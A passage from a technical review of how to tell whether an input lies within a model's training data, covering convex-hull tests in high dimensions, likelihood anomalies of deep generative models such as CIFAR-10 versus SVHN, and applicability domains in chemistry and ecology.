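Other shapes of data can need even more points. Chakraborti and colleagues list known thresholds of about 2.139^d points for data spread evenly through a solid cube and about d^(d/2) for a solid ball. In 100 dimensions, these are about 10^33 and 10^100 points. Giannopoulos and Tziotziou (2025), in *Moments of the Cramér transform of log-concave probability measures*, give bounds for all log-concave distributions, meaning those whose log-density is a concave function. These include the Gaussian and the uniform distribution on any convex shape. For some constants c and C, a new draw almost never falls inside the convex hull of fewer than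 e^(cd) points, and almost always falls inside the hull of more than e^(Cd·ln d) points.

All this assumes that queries and training data are equally spread out. Chakraborti and colleagues quote a lemma that also covers the opposite case. Except with probability at most

2·(N choose d)·(1 − δ)^(N − d),

the hull contains every point of depth δ or more. The first factor appears because only planes through d training points need checking, and (N choose d) counts them. In the test case, the lemma shows that the hull almost certainly contains everything within 2.1 units of the origin. If the queries had a sixth of the spread of the training data, their length would be about 1.7, and nearly all of them would be inside.

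An engineer who can choose where to collect data could therefore make the hull test usable by sampling far beyond the range of designs she wants to assess. But the training points would then be about 10 units from the centre of that range. The error bound for points in the hull depends on squared distances to the training points, so it would be weak there.

### A theorem about a different question

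The first theorem in the paper by Balestriero and colleagues states that, for N points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball, the probability that a new point falls inside their hull tends to 1 if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is smaller. In 100 dimensions the switch would come at about 10^13 points. They credit this theorem to *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* (1988), but there Bárány and Füredi proved a different result, about when every point in the sample is a vertex of the hull, meaning that no point lies in the hull of the others. This is very likely for samples somewhat smaller than 2^(d/2) and very unlikely for samples somewhat larger.

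A single enclosed point is enough to break that condition, and a large sample has many chances to produce one. Similarly, in the birthday problem, two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday, but a newcomer probably shares one with nobody. Bárány and colleagues give the exact connection, known as Efron's formula. For a continuous distribution, the expected number of enclosed points in a sample of N is N times the probability that a new draw falls in the hull of N − 1 points. Around N = 2^50, or about 10^15, the expected number of enclosed points is roughly one, so the chance that a new draw falls inside is only about 10^(−15). The theorem as printed puts that chance near 1.

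The correct figure for the ball is the 10^100 given above, so the mistake makes the task look far easier than it is. Correcting it strengthens the claim that new points fall outside the convex hull. The experiments do not depend on the theorem.

### Why the hull still contains the origin

The other query in the test case is the origin. As explained earlier, the hull misses it only if all the training points lie on one side of some plane through it. Wendel proved in 1962 how likely this is for any continuous distribution that is symmetric about the origin. By symmetry, replacing a point with its mirror image through the origin is equally likely to give the observed sample. Wendel showed that, of the 2^N ways to choose between each point and its mirror image, the number that put all points on one side of a plane doesn't depend on where the points are. This gives

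P(the origin is outside) = 2^(−(N−1)) · Σ (N − 1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1.

The probability that the origin lies outside the hull is also the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. It is exactly one half when N = 2d. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (2021) starts from this case. In 100 dimensions, the origin is therefore equally likely to be inside or outside the hull of 200 points. With 50,000 points, the probability that it is outside is about 10^(−14,742).

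*Hypercontractivity Meets Random Convex Hulls* (2022) shows that, even without symmetry, the mean of any log-concave distribution has at least a 50% chance of lying inside the sample's convex hull once the sample reaches 3e·d points, rounded up, where d is the dimension. In 100 dimensions, that is 816 points. This number grows in proportion to the dimension, whereas the number needed to enclose a new draw grows exponentially.

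Balestriero and colleagues also quote an exact formula by Kabluchko and Zaporozhets for the probability that a new Gaussian point with standard deviation σ is outside the hull of standard Gaussian data. Setting σ = 1 gives the result for a fresh draw, and setting σ = 0 recovers Wendel's formula.

The hull test therefore accepts the origin and rejects almost every fresh draw. The density and distance tests also accept the origin, but a user can set their thresholds to pass 95% of fresh draws. Hull membership has no threshold to adjust, although distance to the hull does provide a score. A later section describes optimizers that use an enlarged hull.

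### What being outside the hull means

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that hull membership does not indicate how well a model generalizes. They are right that being outside the hull cannot by itself make a prediction unreliable, because image classifiers label most test images correctly and nearly all those images are outside. But with almost no test images inside, the experiments cannot show whether predictions would be better there. The test images also come from the same source as the training images, so accuracy on them is weak evidence about inputs that an optimizer picks far from the data.

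Most of the replies concern how far outside the hull the new points are. In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) had already found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the hull, and had measured the distances. The farthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units from the hull in pixel space, while the hull is 13,621 units across at its widest and two training images are on average 4,838 units apart. Yousefzadeh calls this moderate extrapolation.

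The nearest point of the hull was typically a blend of a few training images, 26 in one example, and it could be much closer to the test image than any single training image. Moving a test image to the hull noticeably changed the object it showed, so the gap was not just noise. Yousefzadeh adds that images with randomly shuffled pixels would be orders of magnitude farther from their hull. They can't be that much farther than the farthest test images, which were 3,500 units from the hull, because no two images of this size can be more than about 14,134 units apart, only four times that distance.

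How far a point lies outside the hull can matter much more than whether it is outside. Suppose 4 of 100 coordinates have standard deviation 1, and the other 96 contain only measurement noise with standard deviation 0.001. Multiplying the noisy coordinates by 1,000 gives the 100-dimensional test case, and rescaling never changes whether a point is inside the hull, so a new draw is almost certainly outside. In the original units, however, it usually lies within about 0.01 of the hull. Hull membership doesn't depend on units, which was an advantage earlier, but here it means that negligible noise counts as much as real variation.

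*To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) therefore recommends reporting for each input whether the model extrapolated, in which features and how far, rather than counting every input outside the hull as out-of-distribution. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) uses the affine hull, the smallest flat subspace that contains the training points, to separate two cases. An input outside the convex hull but within the affine hull requires extrapolation, and an input outside both requires what the paper calls hyperpolation. In the test case, new draws require only extrapolation because the training points vary in all 100 directions. The input (1, 50) from the discussion of feature collapse requires hyperpolation because the second coordinate never varied in training.

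Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that Balestriero and colleagues looked for interpolation in the wrong space. A network's last hidden layer may have 128 units, but their activity can follow a curved surface with only a few dimensions. Suppose two units respond most strongly at different places along a line. As an input moves along the line, the pair of responses traces a curve in the plane. An input between two training inputs is inside their convex hull on the line, but its pair of responses is outside the convex hull of the training inputs' responses.

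To recover the underlying space, Bonnasse-Gahot trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses the 128 activities through a narrow layer and then reconstructs them. The original network then classified images from the reconstructed activities. It kept its original accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the narrow layer had only four to eight units. In the space of that layer, the vast majority of test images lay in the convex hull of the training images. More accurate networks needed fewer dimensions.

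The result shows that the answer depends on the coordinates, but it is weak evidence that the training data cover the test images in any deeper sense. For Gaussian data in eight dimensions, e^(d/2) is only about 55 points, and these training sets have tens of thousands, so almost any dataset of that size would enclose most new draws. In the experiment by Balestriero and colleagues, 10 coordinates of a random projection were enough to put 81–89% of test images inside the hull. *Over-parameterization* (2022), a response to their paper, reports that images still require significant extrapolation in a 64-dimensional feature space. A strongly compressed space can also give an unfamiliar input the same code as a familiar one, as in feature collapse.

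Bonnasse-Gahot does not defend the hull as a test either. For a given number of dimensions, he found no obvious relationship between the share of test images inside the hull and a network's accuracy, but networks were more likely to classify an image correctly if it was closer to the training data. *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials* (2021) found that models of atoms predict almost exclusively outside the hull of their training data, and proposed the density of training points as a better guide to where they are accurate.

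## Whether high likelihood marks a familiar input

Unlike the hull test, a density test can accept most new draws from the training distribution, but it is useful only if foreign inputs have lower densities than familiar ones. Nalisnick and colleagues showed that deep generative models can fail this condition badly, even with images that no person would confuse.

### House numbers and photographs

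Nalisnick et al. trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. They then computed the model's likelihoods for other images, including SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Images | Average bits per dimension (lower is more likely) |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
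| A uniform grey image | 0.589 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 |

Images of house numbers average 1.075 fewer bits per dimension than the CIFAR-10 test images. Over 3,072 coordinates, the difference is about 3,300 bits per image, so a typical house number has about 2^3,300 times the density of a typical photograph. The likelihoods of the house numbers as a group lie above those of the photographs, so a few outliers do not explain the difference in averages. The uniform grey image has an even higher likelihood than the house numbers.

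A flow trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits (1.833 bits per dimension) than to new pictures of clothing (2.958). An autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder showed the same effect on both pairs of datasets. However, a flow trained on house numbers gives lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers, as it should.

Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows barely changed the result. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout training.

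The flow's change-of-variables formula combines the likelihood of an image's code with a term for how much the flow stretches space around that image. Images of house numbers had slightly less likely codes than photographs, but a much higher stretching term. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore built a flow that stretches space equally everywhere. House numbers still had a higher likelihood than photographs, so the stretching term cannot be the only cause.

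### A similar mean and a smaller variance

To explain the effect, they approximated the log-likelihood by a quadratic around the mean of the data. If the foreign distribution q and the training distribution p* have the same mean, the linear terms cancel, which leaves

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr(H(Σ_q − Σ_p*)),

where p is the model's density, H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at the mean, and each Σ is a covariance matrix. The log-density normally curves downward around the mean. Inputs that vary less therefore stay closer to its peak and have a higher average likelihood.

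The pixel variances, summed over all positions, are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 in CIFAR-10's three colour channels and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 in SVHN's. With these values, the formula for the flow with equal stretching predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the trained weights are. This would explain why neither averaging flows nor stopping early helped. The formula also predicts that moving every pixel towards mid-grey makes an image more likely, which Nalisnick and colleagues confirmed.

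The same thing happens in the 100-dimensional test case, where we know the density exactly. If foreign inputs come from a Gaussian with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1, their log-density is on average 9.5 nats higher than that of familiar inputs. A random foreign input has a higher density than a random familiar one about 85% of the time. This kind of anomaly can therefore occur without a badly fitted model.

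Pixel variance cannot be the whole explanation for images. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, generated images that were each a single random colour. If the colour values are uniformly distributed, the pixel variances in each channel add up to about 85, more than in CIFAR-10. By the reasoning above, these images should be less likely than photographs, but an ordinary Glow model gave them the higher likelihood in about 98% of comparisons. The calculation for the equal-stretching flow ignores how neighbouring pixels vary together, which probably matters more here than each pixel's own variance.

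### The typical set

A second explanation starts from the origin of the test case, which is the densest point but unlike any draw. Nearly all draws fall in the typical set, where −log p(x) is close to its average over the distribution, which is the entropy H. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed rejecting an input if its likelihood is too far from this average in either direction. The score is

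|−log p(x) − H|.

In the test case, this score equals ½|r² − 100| for a point at distance r from the origin. About 95% of draws score below 14, which means they lie between roughly 8.5 and 11.3 from the origin. The origin itself scores 50, so this test rejects it, unlike the hull, density and distance tests.

Nalisnick and colleagues conjectured that the same thing happens with images. Their flow trained on images of clothing gave an all-black image the highest density of any input they tried, but they never saw the flow generate one. They estimated H from the training images and set the threshold with held-out images, aiming to reject 1% of familiar data.

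Their test averaged the log-likelihoods of the images in each batch. With the flow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten. In the test case with foreign inputs of standard deviation 0.9, a typicality test that rejects 5% of familiar data catches about 23% of single foreign inputs but over 99% of batches of ten. Averaging can't help when an optimizer proposes only one design, because there is no batch.

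Serrà and colleagues tried a similar two-sided score on single images. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC on house numbers from 8.3% to 84.5%. On photographs of faces, it lowered the AUROC from 62.1% to 45.8%, which is worse than guessing.

Larger batches do not always help the typicality test, because inputs from outside the training data can have typical likelihoods. An autoregressive model trained on clothing gave images of printed letters almost the same range of likelihoods as clothing, and the test rejected only 1% of batches of 25 letter images. The same problem arose with a flow trained on celebrity faces and tested on CIFAR-10.

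A learned model's typical set may also differ from that of the true distribution. *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020) found that the two often had little overlap on artificial data. It proposes training several models and accepting only inputs that are typical for all of them.

### Complexity and background

Serrà and colleagues propose, more concretely, that likelihood mostly measures how simple an image is. When they simplified images of random pixels by averaging over larger and larger blocks, the likelihood rose steadily. They also measured the complexity of ordinary images by their losslessly compressed file size. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between file size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96. For detecting images of house numbers, file size alone had an AUROC of 7.7%, almost the same as the 8.3% from Glow's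 likelihood.

Their correction subtracts the compressed size from the number of bits the model needs:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x)/d − L(x),

where d is the number of coordinates and L is the compressed size in bits per dimension. Suppose the model needs 3.5 bits for a photograph and the compressor needs 4.5, so S is −1. If a house number takes 2.4 bits with the model and 2.5 with the compressor, S is −0.1. The house number is more likely but has the stranger score, because the model does little better on it than a general-purpose compressor.

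With a compressor called FLIF, the correction raised Glow's AUROC on house numbers from 8.3% to 95.0%. The AUROC was 73.6% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble CIFAR-10's. But Serrà and colleagues used the training images as the familiar sample, and the score also separated new CIFAR-10 images from those training images with an AUROC of 61.8%. Part of the CIFAR-100 result may therefore come from overfitting. Performance also depends on the compressor. For Glow trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits, the AUROC was 99.7% with FLIF and 49.3% with JPEG2000.

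Ren and colleagues (2019) blamed the background of an image, such as the black area around a digit. As Serrà and colleagues describe the method, it trains a second model on randomly altered copies of the training images and compares the two likelihoods. If an image consists of an independent background b and content c, then

log [p(x)/p₀(x)] = log [p(b)/p₀(b)] + log [p(c)/p₀(c)],

where p₀ is the second model. The background term vanishes if both models describe the background equally well. Ren and colleagues reported an AUROC of 91.2% for CIFAR-10 against house numbers.

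Both corrections are likelihood ratios, because a compressor also defines a probability model in which an input compressed to k bits has probability 2^(−k). They can do worse than the plain likelihood in cases it handles well. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compared them on a variational autoencoder trained on images of clothing. The table gives some of the AUROCs.

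| Foreign images | Likelihood alone | Ratio to background model | Complexity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16.5% | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| House numbers | 99.8% | 54.6% | 99.9% |
| Photographs of scenes (LSUN) | 100% | 99.1% | 50.8% |
| Random noise | 100% | 100% | 49.0% |

Each correction fixes the known failure on digits but does little better than guessing on at least one kind of image that plain likelihood detected almost perfectly.

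### Architecture, entropy and volume

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko et al., 2020) shows that flows learn correlations between nearby pixels and general ways of turning images into codes, neither of which is specific to the training images. Changing the layers of a flow can make it learn more about the content of the images. The reliance on nearby pixels fits the strong link between likelihood and compressed size, since compressors also exploit local regularity. But the details of flows cannot be the whole cause of the failure, because autoregressive models and variational autoencoders can also assign high likelihood to unfamiliar images.

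Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give an explanation that applies to any model with a density. If foreign inputs come from a distribution Q, then

average of −log p(x) over Q = KL(Q ‖ p) + H(Q).

The average log-likelihood that a model p assigns to data from a distribution Q is −KL(Q ‖ p) − H(Q). The divergence KL(Q ‖ p) measures how badly the model describes Q. The entropy H(Q) measures how varied Q is and doesn't depend on the model. A simple foreign dataset has low entropy, so it can have high likelihoods even if the model describes it badly.

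This effect can be large. In experiments by Nalisnick and colleagues, a flow trained on house numbers uses 2.057 bits per dimension to encode new ones, so the entropy of house numbers is at most about that. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 uses 2.389 bits per dimension to encode the same images, so its divergence from the house-number distribution is at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. The CIFAR-10 model describes house numbers badly, but their low entropy hides this by keeping the total number of bits low.

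This also explains why likelihood ratios can work. Subtracting the bits needed under a reference model R cancels H(Q) and leaves KL(Q ‖ p) − KL(Q ‖ R). H(Q) remains in the typicality test, so a larger divergence can offset a lower entropy and leave the likelihood looking normal. The main limitation is that the formula describes averages over a whole distribution, and a single design proposed by an optimizer has no entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also did not measure experimentally how much each term contributes.

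Kamkari and colleagues (2024) explain the anomaly through local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the model's distribution spreads out near an input. Suppose a model almost always draws from the 100-dimensional test case, but one draw in a million comes from a second Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in one direction and 0.001 in the other 99. At the origin, the second Gaussian contributes 10^291 times as much density as the test case. So an input can have an enormous density yet lie in a region so small that the model almost never samples from it. A test could reject such inputs by also requiring the local dimension to be as high as it is for familiar data.

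### Densities depend on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that density would be a poor definition of familiarity even if we knew it exactly, because an object's density depends on how we record the object, and whether it is unusual should not.

Suppose the natural logarithm of a chemical's concentration follows a standard Gaussian. On the logarithmic scale, the density is 0.399 at 0 and 0.054 at −2. To get the density of the concentration itself, we divide by the concentration, which is 1 at the first point and 0.135 at the second, so both densities become 0.399. The second sample, which looked rare on the logarithmic scale, now has the same density as the median. A sample whose logarithm is −1 has a higher density than either, at 0.658.

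In the 100-dimensional test case, the origin moves even further in the ranking. It is the densest point in the original coordinates, but it becomes the least dense if we describe each point by its distance r from the origin and its direction. The density of r is proportional to r^99·exp(−r²/2), which is zero at the origin and highest at about r = 9.95, where the draws are.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that changing coordinates can alter densities almost without limit. For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there are coordinates in which the density at each point equals that score. Other coordinates turn the data into a uniform distribution on a cube, where all points have the same density and both the density test and the typicality test become useless. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of a familiar and a foreign point while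 leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So even when a flow's codes are perfectly Gaussian, their densities do not determine which inputs are foreign.

They also give an example with ordinary pixel colours. Most pixels are various shades of near-black, a few are white, and even fewer are one particular dark grey. Near-black pixels are far more common than white ones but are spread over 1,000 times the volume, so the two groups have the same density. A density test flags only the dark grey pixels, although a viewer would pick out the white ones.

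A ratio of two densities does not depend on the coordinates, because changing them multiplies both densities by the same factor. But the user must supply the second density by guessing where foreign inputs lie. Using density alone also involves such a guess. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) show in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that likelihood is the optimal score if foreign inputs are uniformly distributed. Whether they are uniform depends on the coordinates. For example, inputs that are uniform in concentration are not uniform in its logarithm. The choice of coordinates therefore determines which distribution of foreign inputs the user is assuming.

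This argument rules out density as a universal definition of familiarity, but a density test may still work in well-chosen coordinates. For instance, an engineer may know that a process responds to the logarithm of a concentration. Equal steps on that scale then have similar effects, and in a sparse region few training examples support the model's predictions.

### Every test misses some foreign inputs

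*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no test beats chance against every possible foreign distribution. A test reduces each input to a single number, so many different inputs get the same score. One can therefore build a foreign distribution that produces the same distribution of scores as the training data but favours some inputs over others with the same score.

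In the test case, the density depends only on a point's distance from the origin. Suppose we replace a familiar draw at distance r with the point (r, 0, 0, …, 0), where r is about 10. The new point looks nothing like a familiar draw but has the same density as the one it replaced, so the density test has an AUROC of exactly 50%. The typicality test can't distinguish these points from familiar draws either, even with larger batches. A simple box around the training data rejects nearly all of them.

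The theorem shows that each score fails to detect some kinds of unfamiliar input, though other scores may well detect them. This explains why each of the two likelihood corrections failed on images that plain likelihood detected.

### Whether a better model would remove the anomaly

Zhang and colleagues also dispute the typical-set explanation, which assumes that house numbers have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images, so that even a perfect model would assign them high likelihood. They consider this implausible because nobody would expect to draw a house number from that distribution, even with unlimited samples. In their view, the true density at a house number is zero, and the high likelihood is an estimation error.

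They add that overlapping distributions would have awkward consequences. No test could separate them perfectly, and a wrong model could detect foreign inputs better than a perfect one, since the ideal score is a ratio that also depends on the foreign distribution. But these consequences are ordinary, and both occur with the two overlapping Gaussians in the first section. The argument about what CIFAR-10 contains is therefore stronger.

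A very small estimation error could be enough to give house numbers a higher likelihood than photographs. Suppose a model of CIFAR-10 photographs is perfect except that, once in a million draws, it produces an image from the flow trained on house numbers. This lowers the log-likelihood of a photograph by only about a millionth of a bit. The model gives a house number at least a millionth of the density that the specialised flow does, so encoding it takes at most about 20 more bits, or 0.0065 bits per dimension. House numbers would therefore need about 2.06 bits per dimension, far fewer than the 3.464 that Glow needed for photographs. Neither the model's samples nor its likelihood on held-out photographs would reveal the fault. Better training of the usual kind might not remove it, because doing so would barely improve the training objective.

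Le Lan and Dinh reach the opposite conclusion about perfect models because they assume that the true density is positive everywhere. If the density is instead zero at every foreign input, it stays zero under their coordinate changes, so a perfect model would detect every foreign input in any coordinates. Both arguments are valid, but they make different assumptions about whether the distributions overlap.

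Le Lan and Dinh defend their assumption by pointing out that even slight Gaussian noise in the images makes all densities positive, but this doesn't make the density of a house-number image high. If an image differs from a photograph by 20 standard deviations of the noise at each of 3,072 coordinates, the noise gives it a log-density about 614,000 nats below the peak. The anomaly can be explained without estimation error only if foreign images have high true densities, and noise alone does not make their densities high.

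Zhang and colleagues' account is therefore more plausible for CIFAR-10 and house numbers. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem partly concede this, since the divergence would be infinite if a perfect model gave house numbers zero density, and the observed likelihoods are far from that. Many engineering problems, however, have no clear boundary between possible and impossible designs. In such problems, a perfect density can rank foreign inputs above familiar ones, as the shrunken Gaussian shows. Both sides agree that a detector needs an assumption about what the foreign inputs are like.

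### Diffusion models and learned features

Recent work has returned to likelihood with diffusion models. One approach still works with pixels but tests for typicality. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) trains a series of diffusion models and applies the typicality test to single images, which it describes as the hardest setting. It reports significant gains in detecting house numbers and constant images. The original anomaly appeared on these simple images, so the gains may not carry over to foreign images whose likelihoods look normal.

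The other approach changes the coordinates in which likelihood is computed, using features from a pre-trained network instead of pixels. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) computes likelihoods on such features with the smooth-flow form of a diffusion model. It reports that this performs on par with the best existing methods and concludes that likelihood itself is not at fault. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the features of an image classifier and compared its likelihoods with the leading methods in OpenOOD, a standard benchmark.

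Several of the explanations fit the success of density tests that use a trained network's features. The network can discard much of the pixel detail that dominates an image's likelihood, so simplicity should count for less. The network also supplies the prior knowledge that Le Lan and Dinh say a density test needs, because its training determines which differences between images the features preserve. But they warn that even features containing only relevant information can be rescaled to produce any ranking of densities. The test can also still miss a foreign input if feature collapse gives it nearly the same features as familiar inputs.

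Other detectors use diffusion models without relying on likelihood alone. *EigenScore* (2025), for example, uses the model's posterior covariance, which describes the remaining uncertainty about the original image given a noisy version of it.

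## Whether being within the data predicts that the model is right

A support test checks whether an input lies within the training data, but an engineer who uses one usually wants to know whether the model's prediction is right. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, treat these as separate questions. They call the set of inputs on which a model is correct its scope. A numerical prediction counts as correct when its error is within the user's tolerance. An input that resembles the training data can still lie outside the scope, and one that doesn't can lie within it.

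### Four cases

Guérin and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained on CIFAR-10. It labels 93.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly, but only 55.2% after they brighten the photographs by a factor of 3. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the counts are:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 9,370 | 630 |
| Brightened photographs | 5,520 | 4,480 |

The network can be right or wrong about inputs both within the data and outside it. Within the data, it correctly labels a cat in an ordinary photograph but mislabels one of the ordinary frog photographs. Outside the data, it still recognises a cat at four times the brightness but labels a brightened ship as a plane.

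A perfect detector would reject every brightened photograph and accept every original. Accuracy would then rise from 74% on all 20,000 images to 93.7% on the accepted ones, so being within the data is a useful sign of accuracy here. But the detector would also accept 630 images that the model gets wrong, and the model is right on more than half of the rejected images.

A model can be wrong within the data because it is too simple, like the straight line in the first section, or because the inputs do not determine the answer. It can also be right outside the data if whatever it relies on still holds there, as a cat's outline does in a brighter picture. At twice the original brightness, the network is still right 80.4% of the time, but Guérin and colleagues see no objective way to decide whether those photographs are outside the data.

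### Applicability domains in chemistry

Chemists have long relied on support as a sign of accuracy. Their models, called QSARs (quantitative structure–activity relationships), predict properties such as toxicity from a molecule's structure. Slides from VCCLAB (2006), an online chemistry laboratory, give a small example for 384 aromatic compounds:

toxicity = 0.54·logP + 16.2·Amax − 5.9.

The model predicts toxicity to a single-celled organism, on a logarithmic scale, from logP, which measures how much more readily a compound dissolves in oil than in water, and Amax, which measures how readily it accepts electrons. Two molecules with the same logP and Amax get the same predicted toxicity, even if one poisons the organism in a way that no training compound did.

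The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which coordinates chemical testing among governments, therefore requires a QSAR for regulatory use to have a defined applicability domain. This is the set of chemicals for which its predictions should be reliable. The OECD reasons that QSARs are "reductionist" models, which describe a molecule by a few numbers and so work only for some kinds of chemicals. It published a *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationships* (2007), and its assessment framework (2023) still includes a defined domain in the model checklist.

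In practice, people sometimes treat being within a model's domain as a guarantee that its prediction is reliable. The documentation for ACD/Labs' *ACD/Ames Mutagenicity*, a commercial model that predicts whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria, counts a result as reliable if the model is valid and the chemical lies within its domain.

Sheridan, Feuston and colleagues (2004), in *Similarity to Molecules in the Training Set Is a Good Discriminator*, used 20 datasets from the drug company Merck to test how well being within the training data predicts a model's accuracy. They repeatedly left out some of the molecules, trained a model on the rest and compared its errors on the left-out molecules with several possible warning signs. The two useful signs were a molecule's similarity to the nearest training molecule and the number of training molecules above a chosen similarity to it. A common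 way to measure similarity is to divide the number of structural fragments that two molecules share by the number that occur in either. If one has 20 fragments, the other has 25 and they share 15, the similarity is 15/30, or 0.5.

Sheridan and colleagues found smaller prediction errors for molecules with closer or more numerous neighbours, whichever modelling method they used. The trend was weaker for many of the diverse training sets. It was stronger where similar molecules tended to have similar activity, as one would expect from the Lipschitz bound. The choice of distance also matters, since the VCCLAB slides report no relationship between error and one of the distances they examine.

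### The area of applicability in ecology

Ecologists face the same problem when they map soil organisms or plant species over whole continents. One global map of soil nematodes includes predictions for central Africa, although none of its training samples came from there. *Predicting into unknown space* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2021) proposes showing predictions only within an "area of applicability", where the accuracy measured in testing should still hold on average.

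They first divide each input variable by its standard deviation and multiply it by its importance to the model. The dissimilarity index of a new location is then

DI = distance to the nearest training point / average distance between training points.

In one of their illustrations, the nearest training point is 2.46 units away and training points are on average 2.29 units apart, so DI is 1.07.

The threshold comes from cross-validation, which splits the training data into parts, called folds, and tests the model on each fold after training it on the others. Meyer and Pebesma compute each training point's DI using only points in other folds, so it measures how far the point is from the data used to train the model before testing it on that point. The threshold is the largest of these values after removing outliers, which are values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile.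 For instance, if the lower and upper quartiles are 0.1 and 0.3, any value above 0.6 is an outlier.

Checking that accuracy holds inside the area requires the true value at every location. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in a preprint of the same title, therefore simulated 81 quantities across Europe, each determined by climate. They sampled each quantity at 25, 50, 75 and 100 random locations, three times per sample size, which gave 972 mapping tasks. They set the threshold slightly differently, at the 95th percentile of the cross-validated DI values. The error inside the resulting area differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average, while the error outside it was much larger.

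In one of these tasks, the simulated quantity ranged from 0 to 1 and the model learned from 50 locations. The root-mean-square error was 0.08 in cross-validation, 0.07 inside the area, 0.38 outside it and 0.10 over the whole map. These figures imply that about 4% of the map lay outside the area and contributed roughly half of the total squared error. DI correlated at 0.71 with the absolute error, whereas the spread among the random forest's trees showed a different spatial pattern from the errors.

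The area depends on how the user splits the data for cross-validation. When Meyer and Pebesma took 500 samples in 50 tight clusters, leaving out random samples gave a cross-validation error of 0.021 and a small area, inside which the true error was 0.024. Leaving out whole clusters gave an error of 0.039 and a larger area, inside which the true error was 0.043. Both areas are valid, but the model is less accurate across the larger one. In each case, the cross-validation error was close to the true error inside the area. This is an advantage over a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, which does not by itself indicate how accurate the model is.

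The simulations were a favourable test of the method because climate fully determined each simulated quantity, so most errors came from gaps in the data. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker relationship between DI and error where the inputs predict the outcome poorly. They also note that the error at a high DI is unknown and not necessarily large.

DI also ignores how many training points are nearby. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2024), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, therefore count the training points within the DI threshold. In simulations with 100 samples, accuracy tended to rise with the count, much as Sheridan and colleagues found for molecules. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes software that calculates both DI and this count.

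### What a perfect detector would still miss

Guérin and colleagues tested whether detecting foreign inputs is a good substitute for detecting errors. They paired each of three familiar image datasets with nine foreign ones and used two networks, which gave 54 scenarios. The foreign images belonged to unknown classes, had been blurred, brightened or pixelated, or contained small changes designed to fool the network. Because they knew where each image came from, they could simulate a detector that always tells familiar images from foreign ones.

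Every prediction on an unknown class is wrong, so the detector should catch errors best when the test includes unknown classes. Even then, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the scenarios, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed a larger share of errors with altered images, and it also rejected many correct predictions.

The share of errors a detector catches depends on how many foreign inputs there are. With 10,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and 10,000 images of unknown classes, a perfect detector would catch 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. With 100 foreign images, it would catch 100 of 730, or 14%. In both cases, 93.7% of the accepted predictions are right, which is the accuracy already measured in ordinary testing. One can therefore defend using a support test to keep a measured accuracy valid, as Meyer and Pebesma do, but it doesn't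 help someone who needs an error rate below 6.3%.

Detectors rank differently by the share of errors they catch than by the share of foreign images they catch. Of six detectors that Guérin and colleagues compared, one that draws boxes around the training features caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of foreign images. Published detection rates for foreign images, including those in earlier sections, are therefore a weak guide to which test will prevent errors. Leaving out training images that the network misclassified made the boxes tighter and raised the share of errors they caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of rejections that were errors stayed at about 68%.

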